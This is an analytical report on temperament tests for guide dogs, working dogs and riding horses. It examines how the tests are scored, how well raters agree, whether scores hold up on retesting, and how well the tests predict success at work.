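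Heron, a female puppy scored on a practice checklist from IWDBA (2024), crouched a little at an umbrella, investigated it and improved with repetition. The scorers rated her fear of objects as very mild and found no fear of stairs or strangers. Another puppy, Henna, dragged the umbrella and chewed its material, according to her IWDBA sheet. She reacted very mildly to stairs and minded the physical examination slightly more than Heron did.

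The first set of scores combines the room test with observations from earlier sessions in which staff introduced the puppy to new things. West recommends three to six of these sessions. The scores therefore depend less on one good or bad day, but a scorer who already has an opinion of the puppy may see what they expect to see.

Later assessments look more like the job. Between about 4 and 13 months of age, most dogs go on two walks in town with their volunteer raiser while a trainer observes. At 18 months, the dog returns to the school for another room test of 10 to 15 minutes, with a handler it has never met. About three months into formal training, the dog's instructor puts on a blindfold and lets the dog guide, then scores the checklist from this trial and the previous month's work. A harder blindfold trial follows roughly three months later, before the school places the dog with a blind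 person. The settings and people differ between stages, which makes the scores harder to compare.

### Why Guiding Eyes replaced a questionnaire

Guiding Eyes had previously used the Canine Behavioral Assessment and Research Questionnaire (C-BARQ), which an owner, raiser or handler who knows the dog fills in from memory. The questionnaire is cheap and can cover months of ordinary life, including situations that would be difficult or unkind to stage. But the answers depend on the person's memory and honesty, and Brady and colleagues warn that affection for the dog may bias them. An examiner unfamiliar with a young dog may also know too little about it to answer at all.

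The school objected mainly to the questionnaire's content. *Development of a modified C-BARQ for evaluating behavior in working dogs* (Hare, Essler and colleagues, 2024) explains that researchers developed the questionnaire to study behavior problems in pets. It lacks items on harness sensitivity and willingness to work. Its answers helped somewhat to predict which dogs would succeed, but according to Hilby and colleagues, the predictive questions did not match the main reasons Guiding Eyes was dropping dogs. A trainer could therefore learn that a dog was likely to fail, but not what to work on.

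Guiding Eyes also wanted to breed better dogs, so it needed traits with reasonable heritability, the share of variation in a trait that genetic differences explain. Chen and colleagues reported very low heritability for C-BARQ traits at the school, compared with 32% to 56% for five traits from the Behavior Checklist's puppy test. The checklist's real advantage may be smaller. Riser, Russenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Genomic information increases prediction accuracy of behavior traits of Labrador Retrievers*, estimated only 8% to 21% for 17 checklist traits scored before formal training at two guide dog schools. They suggest that years of selective breeding may have reduced the genetic variation.

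Serpell first created the checklist to validate the C-BARQ. Working dog breeders then spent ten years making it precise enough for breeding decisions. It still consists mainly of faults, so an excellent score mostly means that a dog did nothing wrong. Brady and colleagues argue that confidence is a separate trait from lack of fear, and they found that positive traits such as willingness to work were more clearly linked to working success than fearfulness was. A school that scores only faults could fail to distinguish an eager dog from one that is merely untroubled.

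### Tests for riding horses

Horse tests use many of the same props. In a novel-object test, the examiner gives the horse time to notice something unfamiliar and show curiosity by approaching it. *Horse Behavior, Physiology and Emotions during Habituation to a Treadmill* describes one in which a horse walks freely around an indoor arena for two minutes before an open umbrella is lowered from the ceiling. A camera then records the horse for another five minutes. Opening an umbrella suddenly mostly tests how strongly the horse startles. In *Elevated Sensitivity to Tactile Stimuli in Stereotypic Horses*, an experimenter crouched near a bucket of food and opened an umbrella a meter away.

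Handling tests also involve a person. In the treadmill study, a handler led each horse toward a plywood bridge, two meters wide and four meters long, lying on the ground. The handler kept slight tension on the rope but did not force the horse, which had three attempts to cross. Refusal may reflect fear, but it may also reflect how well the horse has been trained to follow a handler.

The French researcher Léa Lansade and her colleagues built a broader set of tests around five traits: fearfulness, need for company, reaction to people, activity and sensitivity to touch. *Stress affects instrumental learning based on positive or negative reinforcement* applied this approach in a box 2.7 by 8.1 meters, with a quiet second horse tied outside to keep loneliness from affecting the results. An unfamiliar person stood still for three minutes while the researchers counted how often the horse sniffed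 or nibbled them. The researchers measured sensitivity to touch by pressing thin filaments against the horse's skin. *The horse's temperament*, from the French national horse institute (IFCE), describes a movable enclosure that examiners always set up the same way. But *Exploring factors that influence the behavior response to novel object tests* found no standard procedure for horses, and researchers have used arenas, paddocks and the horse's own stable.

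Riders know how a horse behaves at work, so their assessments provide another kind of evidence. Rundgren, Blokhuis and colleagues (2003) compared these assessments with test responses in *Responses of horses in behavioural tests correlate with temperament assessed by riders*. According to *Does Work Affect Personality?*, work by Kathalijne Visser, a member of that team, linked standing in front of a bridge and refusing to cross with the description "spooky." This gives the test some support from outside the test setting.

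Breeding organizations also use riders as examiners. In a typical performance test, a professional briefly rides the horse and marks its rideability, meaning how easy and comfortable it is to ride. According to the trade publication Breeding News, nobody calibrates the riders against one another beforehand. Earlier training and personal taste also affect the mark. König von Borstel and Glißman, in *Alternatives to Conventional Evaluation of Rideability in Horse Performance Tests*, sought a more objective measure by recording rein tension in 46 horses during dressage training. Measurable behavior still needs interpreting. von Borstel, Pasing and Gauly (2011), in *Towards a more objective assessment of equine personality*, cautioned against treating head-tossing simply as a sign of poor temperament. A horse that tosses its head because of pain or rough hands would get a low mark for someone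 else's mistake.

*Practical considerations regarding the implementation of a temperament test* (2014) reports the largest trial, which added temperament testing to horses' performance tests. Of the 1,028 horses exposed to five stimuli, 62% were ridden and the rest were led by hand. Scores for reactivity averaged between 6.7 and 7.6, with standard deviations of just over 2. The usual personality marks averaged between 7.7 and 8.2, with standard deviations of only 0.5 to 0.8. A buyer can learn little from a mark when nearly every horse gets about an 8. The wider spread of the new scores is an improvement only if it reflects real differences, since random marks would spread out too. In most cases the rider or handler had no influence on the scores, which is encouraging.

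Testing with a rider also makes the test more like the horse's job. According to a summary by Mad Barn, a horse nutrition company, a 2011 study by König von Borstel and others concluded that ridden, led and free tests can all give valid results if the examiner chooses the right measures. The researchers still preferred to test riding horses under a rider, because that is how people will use them.

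### Averages and lowest scores

After scoring many reactions, an examiner has to combine the scores. Taking the mean, which is the obvious method, can hide a dangerous score among good ones. Guide dog trainers group reactions to noise, traffic, new places, objects, walking surfaces and car rides under the heading "environmental soundness." Suppose a dog scores 5 on five of these but 1 on traffic, because it panics beside a busy road. Its mean would still look excellent, at 26/6, or about 4.3.

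Hilby and colleagues counted a mean group score of 3 or more as favorable. A dog could react severely to three of the six items and still pass, since three 5s and three 1s average exactly 3. They therefore repeated their analysis using the lowest score in each group, which better identified dogs that would score poorly again. For "resilience," 25% of poor early scores were followed by another poor score using the lowest item, compared with 3% using the mean. Part of that increase arises because the lowest of several scores is low more often than their average, both early and late. Among dogs with favorable early scores, the share that later scored well fell from 98% with the mean to 86% with the lowest item.

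The lowest score is also more easily distorted by rating errors. If a rater has a 5% chance of wrongly giving a low score on any one item, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such mistake across ten items is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A school that rejected every dog with even one low score would lose many good dogs. Repeating the situation before deciding would catch some of these mistakes.

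Another option is to set a minimum for each item that matters. EMFTHA's *Attachment 11 Performance Test* (2021), a horse association's score sheet for riding horses, requires at least 6 out of 10 each for character, temperament, courage, endurance and rideability. It also requires an average of 6, which is redundant because a horse that meets every minimum already averages at least 6. Requiring a higher average, perhaps 7, would exclude horses that barely pass every item, and the minimums would still exclude those with one very bad result. For a guide dog, a strict minimum makes more sense for aggression or fear of traffic than for sniffing.

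### Agreement between observers

All of these scores depend on the person holding the pen. IAABC's *Behavior Checklist (BCL) Certification*, from the International Association of Animal Behavior Consultants, describes an exam for raters. Candidates score six randomly selected videos, and the association compares their answers with reference scores. They need a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.61, and the certificate lasts 24 months. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

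kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance matters when most dogs behave well. Suppose a candidate and the reference scorer each rate 80% of reactions as "absent" and 20% as "mild." They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5, and the candidate fails. Passing would take about 88% agreement. Basic kappa weights all disagreements equally, so mistaking a severe reaction for an absent one counts the same as confusing "absent" with "very mild."

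Riser and colleagues take the exam results as evidence that people around the world can learn to score consistently. That conclusion is reasonable for videos, where every rater sees the same behavior from the same angle. Live scoring is harder, and Hilby and McCue accept that small differences between certified raters probably remain. Comparing raters can also reveal a badly written item. In 2022 the checklist's editors rewrote the definition of aggression toward strangers because raters did not distinguish it well enough from fear of strangers.

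There is little published evidence on other dog tests. Brady and colleagues found 16 papers on behavioral tests relevant to working dogs, and only four reported agreement between observers. The reviewers asked for more data and received none. Some of the four reported only a significant correlation, which is a weaker result than agreement. If one rater always scores a point lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly but never match. Schools may have better data in their own files, which the review did not cover.

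Using one rater avoids disagreement between raters but can hide a gradual change in that rater's standards. In the program described in *Breeding values and index creation for health and behavior traits*, a single trainer scored every dog's trainability from 1983 to 2007. According to the paper, the trainer's interpretation may have drifted.

Sensors could provide a check on experts' scores. West reports that a computer model using puppies' heart signals matched experts' checklist scores with about 93% accuracy, which suggests the experts are responding to something physical. But a model trained to reproduce their scores will also reproduce their shared mistakes, and high accuracy is easier to reach if most puppies get similar scores.

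Evidence for horses is mixed too. Beef Magazine, reporting on the rein-tension research, noted low agreement between riders and judges in many cases. Some disagreement is legitimate, because a rider feels the horse's mouth and back while a judge sees its movement from the ground. Simpler behaviors are easier to score consistently. The researchers who opened the umbrella beside the food bucket reported only measures on which observers agreed closely, and left out behaviors that fewer than 40% of the horses showed. Leaving out rare behaviors suits a study of typical reactions, but a safety examiner would want to keep a kick or a bolt even if only one horse did it.

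### Temperament, personality and character

Specialists disagree about what to call what they measure. Brady and colleagues would reserve "temperament" for emotion and how an animal regulates it, and "personality" for broader, biologically based traits. They suggest "character" or "behavior profile" for a record of what an animal does in particular situations. By these definitions, the C-BARQ measures character, although its developers call it a behavior and temperament assessment. The EMFTHA sheet gives separate marks for character and temperament. French horse specialists use "temperament" and "personality" for much the same tests.

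The word used to describe a test result affects how broadly people apply it. Calling a dog "fearful" because it flinched at a gunshot suggests that it will also fear thunder, strangers and slippery floors, and supporting that claim takes evidence from several kinds of situation. Trainers of explosives-detection dogs have a similar difficulty with "focus" and "possession," because programs define and score these terms differently, as *Investigation of the Behavioral Characteristics of Dogs Purpose-Bred* points out. Two dogs with the same possession score may have done different things to earn it, so a buyer also needs to know what each examiner asked the dog to do.

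## Whether animals score the same when tested again

A certificate assumes that a dog would behave similarly on a later day, which raters can't show by agreeing about what it did on one day. Researchers check this assumption by repeating the test after weeks, months or years, and what they find depends partly on how they compare the two sets of scores.

### Comparing two scores for the same animal

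A correlation measures how well the animals keep their order, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Suppose four puppies score 1, 2, 3 and 4 for confidence, and a year later they score 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, although every score has changed. That would satisfy a breeder who wants the boldest puppy in the litter, but not an issuer with a fixed pass mark of 3, because one puppy has gone from a fail to a pass.

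Cohen's kappa, which is used in the raters' exam to measure how much two people's scores agree beyond chance, can also compare scores from two dates. The observed agreement is then the share of dogs that get the same score both times, and the chance agreement is the share that would do so if the two scores were unrelated. None of the four puppies gets the same score twice, so their kappa is −0.23, even though their scores on the two dates are perfectly correlated.

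The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between animals rather than from differences in each animal's scores across occasions. One version ignores a shift that all the animals share and would give the four puppies a 1. Another treats the shift as error and would give them 0.77.

Dogs' temperaments often change in similar ways as they age. Turcsán, Wallis and colleagues (2020), in *Individual and group level personality change across the lifespan in dogs*, tested 217 pet Border collies aged six months to 15 years. Interest in novelty was about 1.7 standard deviations lower in the oldest group than in the youngest. A dog could therefore fall below a fixed cutoff for curiosity while remaining as curious as other dogs its age.

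A score may also change because of measurement error. To separate this from real change, Turcsán and colleagues retested 37 of the dogs after an average of 3.8 years, using the same one-hour series of 15 situations. They divided each dog's change in score by the amount of change that measurement error typically produces. They counted a change as real if the result was above 1.96 or below -1.96, because error alone would produce results that extreme in only 5% of dogs. By this standard, scores for activity and independence fell in 8 of 36 dogs and rose in none. The average score for sociability and obedience hardly changed, but five dogs did show such changes, with two scores rising and three falling.

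On every trait, more than three quarters of the dogs showed no reliable change. Some of these dogs may still have changed, because a noisy test makes real change hard to detect. If a test has a reliability of 0.9, a dog's score must change by about 0.9 standard deviations to count as a reliable change. If the reliability is 0.5, the score must change by almost two standard deviations.

An earlier paper on the same dogs, *Personality traits in companion dogs*, reported intraclass correlations of 0.48 to 0.75 between the two tests. Those figures are for the average of the two tests, which is more reliable than either test alone. The paper's other statistics imply 0.32 to 0.60 for a single test, which is all an examiner usually has. Two observers scoring the same video agreed much more closely, at 0.72 to 0.97 on the same basis, so most of the inconsistency came from the dogs or the occasion.

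Interest in novelty was the least repeatable trait, perhaps because every test used the same toy, which was new to the dogs only the first time. Dogs that had loved the toy at first lost interest, and cautious dogs grew bolder.

### Guide dogs from puppyhood to placement

Hilby and colleagues studied far more dogs, collecting 15,374 Behavior Checklists for 3,969 Labradors born at Guiding Eyes between 2008 and 2020. They measured consistency in 3,440 of the dogs and used the other 529 to check how they had grouped the checklist's items. Each dog had two to eight assessments, with an average of four.

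The average kappas were low. When the researchers grouped items that tend to rise and fall together and took the mean of each group, kappa averaged between 0.10 for distraction and 0.24 for arousal. For groups that the school's trainers had defined, it averaged between 0.03 and 0.17. These averages cover every pair of assessments, including pairs more than a year apart, and some pairs agreed much better:

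| Assessments | Kappa, using mean scores |
|---|---|
| Walks in town at 8 and 13 months | 0.84 for resilience |
| Walks in town at 4 and 13 months | 0.79 for arousal |
| Two blindfold trials, about 3 months apart | 0.46 to 0.72 for five of the trainers' groups |

Scores on the puppy test at seven to eight weeks agreed with almost none of the later results. They did not agree even with scores on the room test at 18 months, which is built in much the same way. Using a similar test was evidently not enough to make up for the dogs' change from puppy to adult.

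Among older dogs, it is harder to tell whether the short interval or the similar setting produced the agreement, because the similar assessments were also close together in time. They also involved some of the same people, so some of the agreement may come from a familiar handler on the walks, or from an instructor at the blindfold trials who already has a firm opinion of the dog.

The positive predictive values look far better than the kappas. "Positive" in this study means a favorable score, so the positive predictive value is the share of dogs with good early scores that also scored well later. It averaged 97% to 98% for the statistical groups with mean scores, and 85% to 98% for both kinds of group with the lowest item in each group. The negative predictive value, the share of dogs with poor early scores that scored poorly again, averaged only 3% to 9% for the statistical groups with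 mean scores, and 10% to 25% for both kinds of group with the lowest item.

Hilby and colleagues conclude that the checklist predicts very well for dogs with good scores. But a useless test could produce similar numbers. Suppose 2,000 dogs take a test twice, and each dog has a 95% chance of scoring well each time, purely by luck:

| | Good second score | Poor second score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
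| Good first score | 1,805 | 95 | 1,900 |
| Poor first score | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Total | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |

Of the dogs that scored well, 95% score well again, but only 5% of the poor scorers score poorly again. The two results match for 1,810 dogs, or 90.5%, which is exactly the agreement expected by chance (0.95² + 0.05²), so kappa is zero. The positive predictive value is high only because nearly all the dogs score well.

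It is more useful to compare how often poor and good early scorers score poorly later. In the invented table, 5% of both groups get a poor second score. The Guiding Eyes figures for resilience also differ little when the researchers use the mean, with about 3% of poor early scorers later scoring poorly, compared with about 2% of good early scorers. When they use the lowest item, the figures are 25% and 14%, so the early score does give some information about the later one.

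Scores were much more consistent between the two blindfold trials. On emotional composure, judged by the lowest item, 62% of the dogs that scored poorly in the earlier trial also scored poorly in the later one, compared with 17% of those that had scored well. On chasing, the figures were 38% and 4%. A poor score halfway through formal training is therefore a serious warning, unlike a poor score at eight weeks.

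The data may understate how often a poor score would persist if nobody tried to correct the dog's faults. At the time, 15% to 30% of puppies left the guide dog program after the puppy test and so never received a second score. The school dropped more dogs later, and trainers worked on the faults of those that stayed. A low negative predictive value could therefore mean that the early score was wrong, that training corrected the fault, or that the worst dogs had already left the program. To tell which, the school would have to keep poor scorers without trying to improve them, but Hilby and colleagues say that schools cannot afford to keep dogs just to retest them.

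Kappa also compares the scores directly, so a dog that drops from 5 to 4 counts as a disagreement, whereas the predictive values depend only on whether a score is below 3. This helps to explain how resilience could have a kappa of 0.84 between two walks even though almost no dog with a poor mean on one walk had a poor mean on the next. The agreement was about which dogs were good and which were very good. That distinction can help a school choose breeding stock, but it does little to help an examiner identify unsafe dogs.

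### Puppies and adults in other studies

Few developers of working-dog tests have published retest figures. Of the 16 papers that Brady and colleagues reviewed, four reported them, and three reported whether a rater gave consistent scores within a session. The best retest result was 0.89, for a test that combined its parts into one total score. A study of detection dogs found intraclass correlations of at most 0.28 for traits such as hunting drive and at most 0.13 for possessiveness over toys. A guide dog study found correlations of 0.33 to 0.46 for sociability and play. Results for sensitivity to noise and other unpleasant events were generally low, which is worrying for guide dog schools because fear is the usual reason their dogs fail.

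Brady and colleagues caution that young dogs develop between tests, so a low correlation does not prove that the test is unreliable. But development that shifted every dog's score by the same amount would not lower the correlation. Some dogs must have changed more than others, or the test must have been noisy, and either would be a problem for a certificate.

*Personality Consistency in Dogs* (Fratkin, Sinn and colleagues, 2013) combined 822 estimates from 31 studies of pet and working dogs, and found an average correlation of 0.43 between scores on repeated tests. The last column below uses the correlations to estimate what share of dogs scoring above average on one test would do so again, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The share would be 50% if the scores were unrelated.

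| Comparison | Average correlation | Above average again |
|---|---|---|
| First test before 12 months of age | 0.30 | 60% |
| First test after 12 months | 0.51 | 67% |
| Same test both times | 0.49 | 66% |
| Different tests of the same trait | 0.27 | 59% |
| Adults, less than 10 weeks apart | 0.60 | 70% |
| Adults, 10 to 24 weeks apart | 0.53 | 68% |
| Adults, more than 24 weeks apart | 0.32 | 60% |

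Even with the strongest of these correlations, a prediction about a single dog can be far off. Extreme scores also tend to move back toward the average. With a correlation of 0.51, an adult dog that scores two standard deviations above the mean should, on average, score only about one above it next time. An examiner who picks the calmest dogs should expect them to score as somewhat less calm when retested, even if none of them has changed.

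In puppies, consistency varied by trait. Aggression had a correlation of 0.51, though from only two studies, while fearfulness had 0.24 and responsiveness to training 0.16. Adults had correlations of around 0.5 for nearly every trait. Puppies retested as adults, about 48 weeks later on average, showed no clear difference in consistency from those retested after about eight weeks, while still puppies. Fratkin and colleagues take this as a reason to reconsider the common belief that puppy tests do not work. Puppy tests do seem to measure something lasting, but very little for fearfulness and responsiveness to training.

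The drop from 0.49 to 0.27 when researchers used different tests could come from the change of test, the change of place, or both. Researchers often gave the first test in one place, such as a shelter, and the second in another, such as the new owner's home. A certified dog also faces both changes, because its work differs from the test in its tasks and surroundings.

Some trainers test dogs within days of birth, expecting puppies that suck hard to become keen, playful dogs. Riemer, Müller and colleagues (2014), in *The Predictive Value of Early Behavioural Assessments in Pet Dogs*, tested 99 Border collies aged two to ten days. They recorded each puppy's movements and cries for two minutes, then scored how hard it sucked on an experimenter's finger. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of these measurements predicted behavior at six to seven weeks or in adulthood.

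The test at six to seven weeks did little better. The researchers compared it with an adult test for 45 of the dogs and tested ten relationships, such as whether puppies that played readily became playful adults. Only activity while exploring an unfamiliar room carried over into adulthood. But a study of 45 dogs has roughly an even chance of missing a true correlation of 0.30, so the result is compatible with the average that Fratkin and colleagues found for puppies. The two tests also differed, because the researchers had designed the adult one mainly for other purposes. Riemer and colleagues reply that a relationship too weak to show up in their sample would be of little use for judging an individual dog.

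Littermates also behaved alike on every measure examined from the puppy test, but in the adult test no litter effect remained significant after statistical correction. A puppy's score may therefore partly reflect the home and mother it is about to leave. The age at testing could matter too, because puppies tend to become more fearful at around nine or ten weeks, after many breeders and schools have tested them.

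### Horses over months and years

Young horses show the same weak link between infancy and later life. In *Exploratory behaviour towards novel objects is associated with enhanced learning*, Christensen, Ahrendt and colleagues (2021) tested 44 foals at five months, when they had to pass unfamiliar objects to reach their mothers. At one year, the horses took two more tests with food as the reward, one with the old objects and one with new ones.

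| Reaction | 5 months to 1 year, new objects | Between the two tests at 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent touching the objects | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Time spent alert, with head and neck raised | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Average heart rate | Not significant | 0.86 |

Heart rate was the most repeatable measure at one year and the least repeatable between the two ages. The mother's presence may have calmed the most fearful foals and hidden differences between them. But *Fearfulness in horses* (Lansade, Bouissou and Erhard, 2008) also found that heart rate had limited stability as horses grew up. A precise instrument can give repeatable readings at one age without measuring a lasting trait.

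Some behavior was consistent across repeated tests. The French team tested 110 ponies and horses at 8 and 18 months, and 54 of them again at two and a half years. The most stable signs of fearfulness included how often a horse licked or nibbled a new object, how long it took to step onto an unfamiliar surface, and how far it fled when an umbrella opened. In *Reactivity to humans*, Lansade and Bouissou (2008) found that reactions to people were also stable from 8 months, but established this only for horses without frequent human contact. Working horses have such contact every day, which could change how they respond.

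The age at the first test can matter more than the interval between tests. Christensen, Beblein and Malmkvist (2020), in *Development and consistency of fearfulness in horses from foal to adult*, followed 25 stallions that people had handled very little. The horses' reactions were more consistent between one year and three and a half years than between five months and one year, although the later interval was more than three times as long. The change from foal to weaned yearling seems to have disrupted their reactions more than the next two and a half years did. A foal's alertness was still the best early predictor of its later behavior.

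The evidence on adult horses is less encouraging. *Living the good life?*, a review of horse behavior, cites a study in which adult horses did not react consistently across a novel-object test and a test before feeding. Another review, *Psychological factors affecting equine performance*, notes that researchers have repeatedly found the same traits in horses over time, but have much less evidence that an individual horse keeps the same level of a trait. A horse's scores may change because it learns the test or matures.

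*Complete or standardized temperament tests*, from the French horse institute (IFCE), describes five dimensions of temperament as predictable from eight months of age and apparently stable until at least three years. The studies by Lansade and Christensen used rank correlations, so they mostly support the narrower claim that horses keep a similar order relative to one another. A nervous yearling will probably be among the more nervous horses at three, but these correlations don't show whether it will be calm enough for a riding school.

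### How long a certificate could rest on one test

For adult dogs, the evidence supports relying on a test for about three months, provided that the test setting resembles the one in which the dog will work. The two blindfold trials were about that far apart, and consistency in the pooled studies was highest at intervals under ten weeks. By six months there is a strong case for retesting, since the average correlation for longer gaps is only 0.32. Relying on a test for longer would require evidence about the particular trait. Activity and independence in the pet collies might qualify, since the intraclass correlation for a single test was 0.60 after nearly four years. A puppy's score can help a school decide where to send the puppy, but it cannot support a certificate for the adult dog.

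The limit may need to be shorter for old animals. Turcsán and colleagues found that four of the 40 collies over the age of eight were extremely active, and they suspected age-related impairment. If a working dog changed like this soon after passing a test, a certificate valid for several years would become inaccurate well before it expired.

An issuer could also test the animal more than once before deciding. If two tests correlate at 0.5 and their errors are independent, the average of two tests has a reliability of 0.67 and the average of four has 0.80. The sessions should be on different days, in the same kind of setting but with different objects, so that the animal does not get used to a particular object, such as an umbrella. Averaging removes much of the noise of a single day, but the issuer still cannot tell how the animal will change after the last session, so the certificate would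 need an expiry date.

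## Whether the tests predict success at work or later aggression

Most dogs bred for assistance work never do it. Bray, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Predictive Models of Assistance Dog Training Outcomes*, put the usual success rate at 30% to 50%. At Canine Companions, the charity whose dogs they studied, it averaged 43% over 13 years, even excluding breeding dogs and dogs released for medical reasons. Raising and training one candidate can cost up to $50,000, so schools would benefit greatly from knowing early which dogs will fail. To be useful for this, a test must be more accurate than simply predicting that every dog will fail, which would be right about 60% of the time.

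### Predicting which dogs will qualify

Successful dogs tend to have scored better when they were young. Bray and colleagues cite a study of five organizations that found this for 27 of 36 traits. But a school can't decide what to do with a particular dog from a difference between averages, because the scores of successful and unsuccessful dogs can overlap heavily.

Bray and colleagues built statistical models on two thirds of their dogs and tested the models on the remaining third to see how well scores predicted individual outcomes. They counted a dog as a success if it stayed with the person it was placed with for at least a year, and as a failure if the charity released it because of its behavior. The volunteers who raised the dogs had filled in the C-BARQ questionnaire when the dogs were about a year old. Staff gave a ten-minute temperament test when the dogs were about 18 months old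 and in their first week of professional training. In the test, a stranger handled the dog as a vet would, a trash bag fell toward it, someone dragged a heavy chain across metal, and a rag jerked away on a string. The dog also met a life-sized stuffed sheepdog and a hooded figure who yelled and struck the ground with a cane.

| | C-BARQ questionnaire | Temperament test |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs in the study | 3,569 | 5,967 |
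| Correct predictions for new dogs | 68% | 66% |
| Correct if every dog is predicted to fail | 60% | 58% |
| Lowest-scoring tenth: share that failed | 92% | 85% |
| Highest-scoring tenth: share that succeeded | 62% | 72% |

Predictions from the scores were only eight percentage points more accurate than guessing the same outcome for every dog, but the scores were much more informative about the worst dogs. If the charity released the dogs in the lowest tenth on the questionnaire before formal training, it would lose eight dogs that would have succeeded for every 92 failures it avoided. A certificate depends on high scores predicting success. Dogs in the highest tenth on the temperament test succeeded far more often than the average dog, but 28% of them still failed. Bray and colleagues point out that both instruments record almost nothing but problems, which may explain why they identify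 bad candidates better than good ones.

Combining the questionnaire and the test helped mainly with the weakest dogs. Among the 2,990 dogs with both sets of scores, predictions for the lowest fifth were 86% correct, compared with 81% for the questionnaire alone and 78% for the test alone. Some useful predictors are hard to explain. For example, dogs that ate feces or begged for food were more likely to succeed. A model can use such a link even if no one knows what trait explains it, but the link may not hold at a school with different dogs, and Bray and colleagues studied only one organization.

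Harvey, Craigon and colleagues (2017), in *An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome*, tried a more cautious method that makes no prediction about most dogs. They followed 1,401 dogs at Guide Dogs, the British charity. Of these, 816 qualified and 384 left because of their behavior. Supervisors visited each dog every month or two and answered 39 questions about it at 5, 8 and 12 months, marking each answer on a line from "never" to "almost always." The answers formed seven scales, including general anxiety, excitability and adaptability.

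Using 837 of the dogs, the researchers looked for extreme scores that only successful dogs had, which they marked with a green flag, and extreme scores that only dogs later withdrawn for behavior had, which they marked with a red flag. When they applied these cutoffs to the whole group, 69 dogs with green flags qualified and 12 were behavioral failures, so green flags were right 85% of the time. Of the dogs with red flags, 32 were behavioral failures and 10 qualified, so red flags were right 76% of the time. The paper gives 83% for red flags, which does not match its own counts, and it swaps the usual meanings of "sensitivity" and "positive predictive value." Each kind of flag identified only about 8% of the dogs it was meant to find, and nine dogs in ten got neither.

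Even these figures are probably too favorable. They include the 837 dogs used to set the cutoffs, which were chosen so that none of those dogs would be wrongly flagged. Most of the 22 mistakes must therefore have come from the other 363 dogs that qualified or failed for behavior. If all of them did, and the correct flags were spread evenly over old and new dogs, then red flags were right for only about half of the new dogs that got them. Green flags were right for about 62%, slightly less than the share of new dogs that qualified anyway. This is a rough estimate, but Harvey and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not properly cross-validate the system, and they recommend checking it every year.

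Guide Dogs also asks the volunteers who live with its puppies to fill in a questionnaire. In *Concurrent and Predictive Criterion Validity of a Puppy Behaviour Questionnaire* (Hunt, England and colleagues, 2020), volunteers scored dogs at eight months on this questionnaire and on the C-BARQ. Of 261 British dogs, 171 qualified and 90 failed because of their behavior. Five of the nine scales on the charity's questionnaire were linked to whether a dog qualified, compared with two of the eight C-BARQ scales tested. Several of these links were weak, and with 17 scales, about one would reach significance by chance. Only two scales, distractibility and excitability on the charity's questionnaire, would remain significant after a standard correction for the number of tests.

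Distractibility had the largest effect. Each standard deviation of extra distractibility lowered a dog's odds of qualifying by 43%. A dog with the average 66% chance of qualifying would drop to about 52%, which is a reason to train it more but hardly to reject it. Hunt and colleagues do not report how many dogs the questionnaire would have classified correctly.

Hunt and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Harvey and colleagues, who found that anxiety at eight months was clearly linked to the outcome but distractibility was not. Hunt and colleagues found no significant link for anxiety. The two teams studied the same charity's dogs at the same age, but in different years and with different questions and raters. A volunteer who walks a dog every day may see more of its interest in food and other dogs than a visiting supervisor does. Whatever the reason, a school could not safely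 assume that a scale with a familiar name will predict the same thing when someone else fills it in.

A sensor avoids differences between raters. In *Quantifying canine interactions with smart toys assesses suitability for service dog work*, Byrne, Starner and Jackson (2022) put pressure and motion sensors inside a silicone ball and rolled it for each of 40 dogs at Canine Companions, ten times by hand and ten times down a ramp. An earlier analysis of the same dogs had predicted placement correctly for 35 of them (87.5%). Because 30 of the dogs were placed, predicting success for every dog would have been right 75% of the time, so the ball improved on that by five dogs. One of the single measurements, the largest number of bites when a person rolled the ball, also scored 75% but provided no information about which dogs would be placed.

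In the 2022 paper, Byrne and colleagues tried to explain the predictions and found that longer bites went with a lower chance of placement. This finding is less certain than it looks because they treated each roll as a separate data point. Twenty rolls with one dog provide far less evidence about dogs in general than one roll with each of 20 dogs. In the ramp trials, contrary to the finding, the placed dogs held the ball longer per bite on average than the others (0.24 seconds versus 0.14). The group was also unusual, since the dogs had been trained to lie in a brain scanner and 75% of them succeeded, compared with the charity's normal rate of about 40%.

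### Traits that help in one job and not another

The table summarizes the studies that Brady and colleagues reviewed for each job. "Linked" means a study found a statistically significant relationship with some measure of success.

| Behavior in the test | Guide dogs | Police, military and detection dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to work | Linked in three studies | Linked in several studies |
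| Friendliness toward people | Linked in two studies, not in a third | Linked in one study of police dogs |
| Play with objects | Linked in one study of three | Linked in police and detection dogs |
| Aggression toward people | No link reported | Linked in one study of police dogs and one of military dogs |
| Reaction to noise and other unpleasant events | Conflicting results | Conflicting results |

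The results on fear are the most surprising. In one study, dogs that became police dogs had startled more strongly than those that did not. In another, puppies that showed less fear of a noise at seven weeks were less likely to pass police training. In a third, dogs chosen for military work scored higher on fear than those rejected. Some of these results may be due to chance, but a police force that used a guide dog school's cutoff for fear could reject dogs that would have served it well.

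Brady and colleagues caution that a significant link can still be too weak to be useful for judging individual dogs. The studies ranged in size from 43 guide dogs to 587, and they measured success in different ways, including certification, efficiency tests and competitive trials. A dog that wins trials may not be the best dog on a night patrol. The table therefore gives a rough idea of which traits are worth testing for each job, but it doesn't show how accurate any test would be.

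### Problems with using qualification as the outcome

In most of these programs, the school that tests a dog also decides whether it qualifies. A trainer who remembers a dog panicking at the falling trash bag may read a later hesitation as more proof of bad nerves and release the dog. The test score would then have predicted an opinion that the test helped to form. Harvey and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping their results from the charity until every dog had finished training. But the supervisors who had answered the questions still worked there and could have passed on their impressions in conversation.

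Byrne and colleagues went further, since a sensor in a ball took the measurements and the researchers did not know how the dogs had done. But the charity had already released some of the dogs before the experiment, so for those dogs the measurements matched a past decision rather than predicting a future one.

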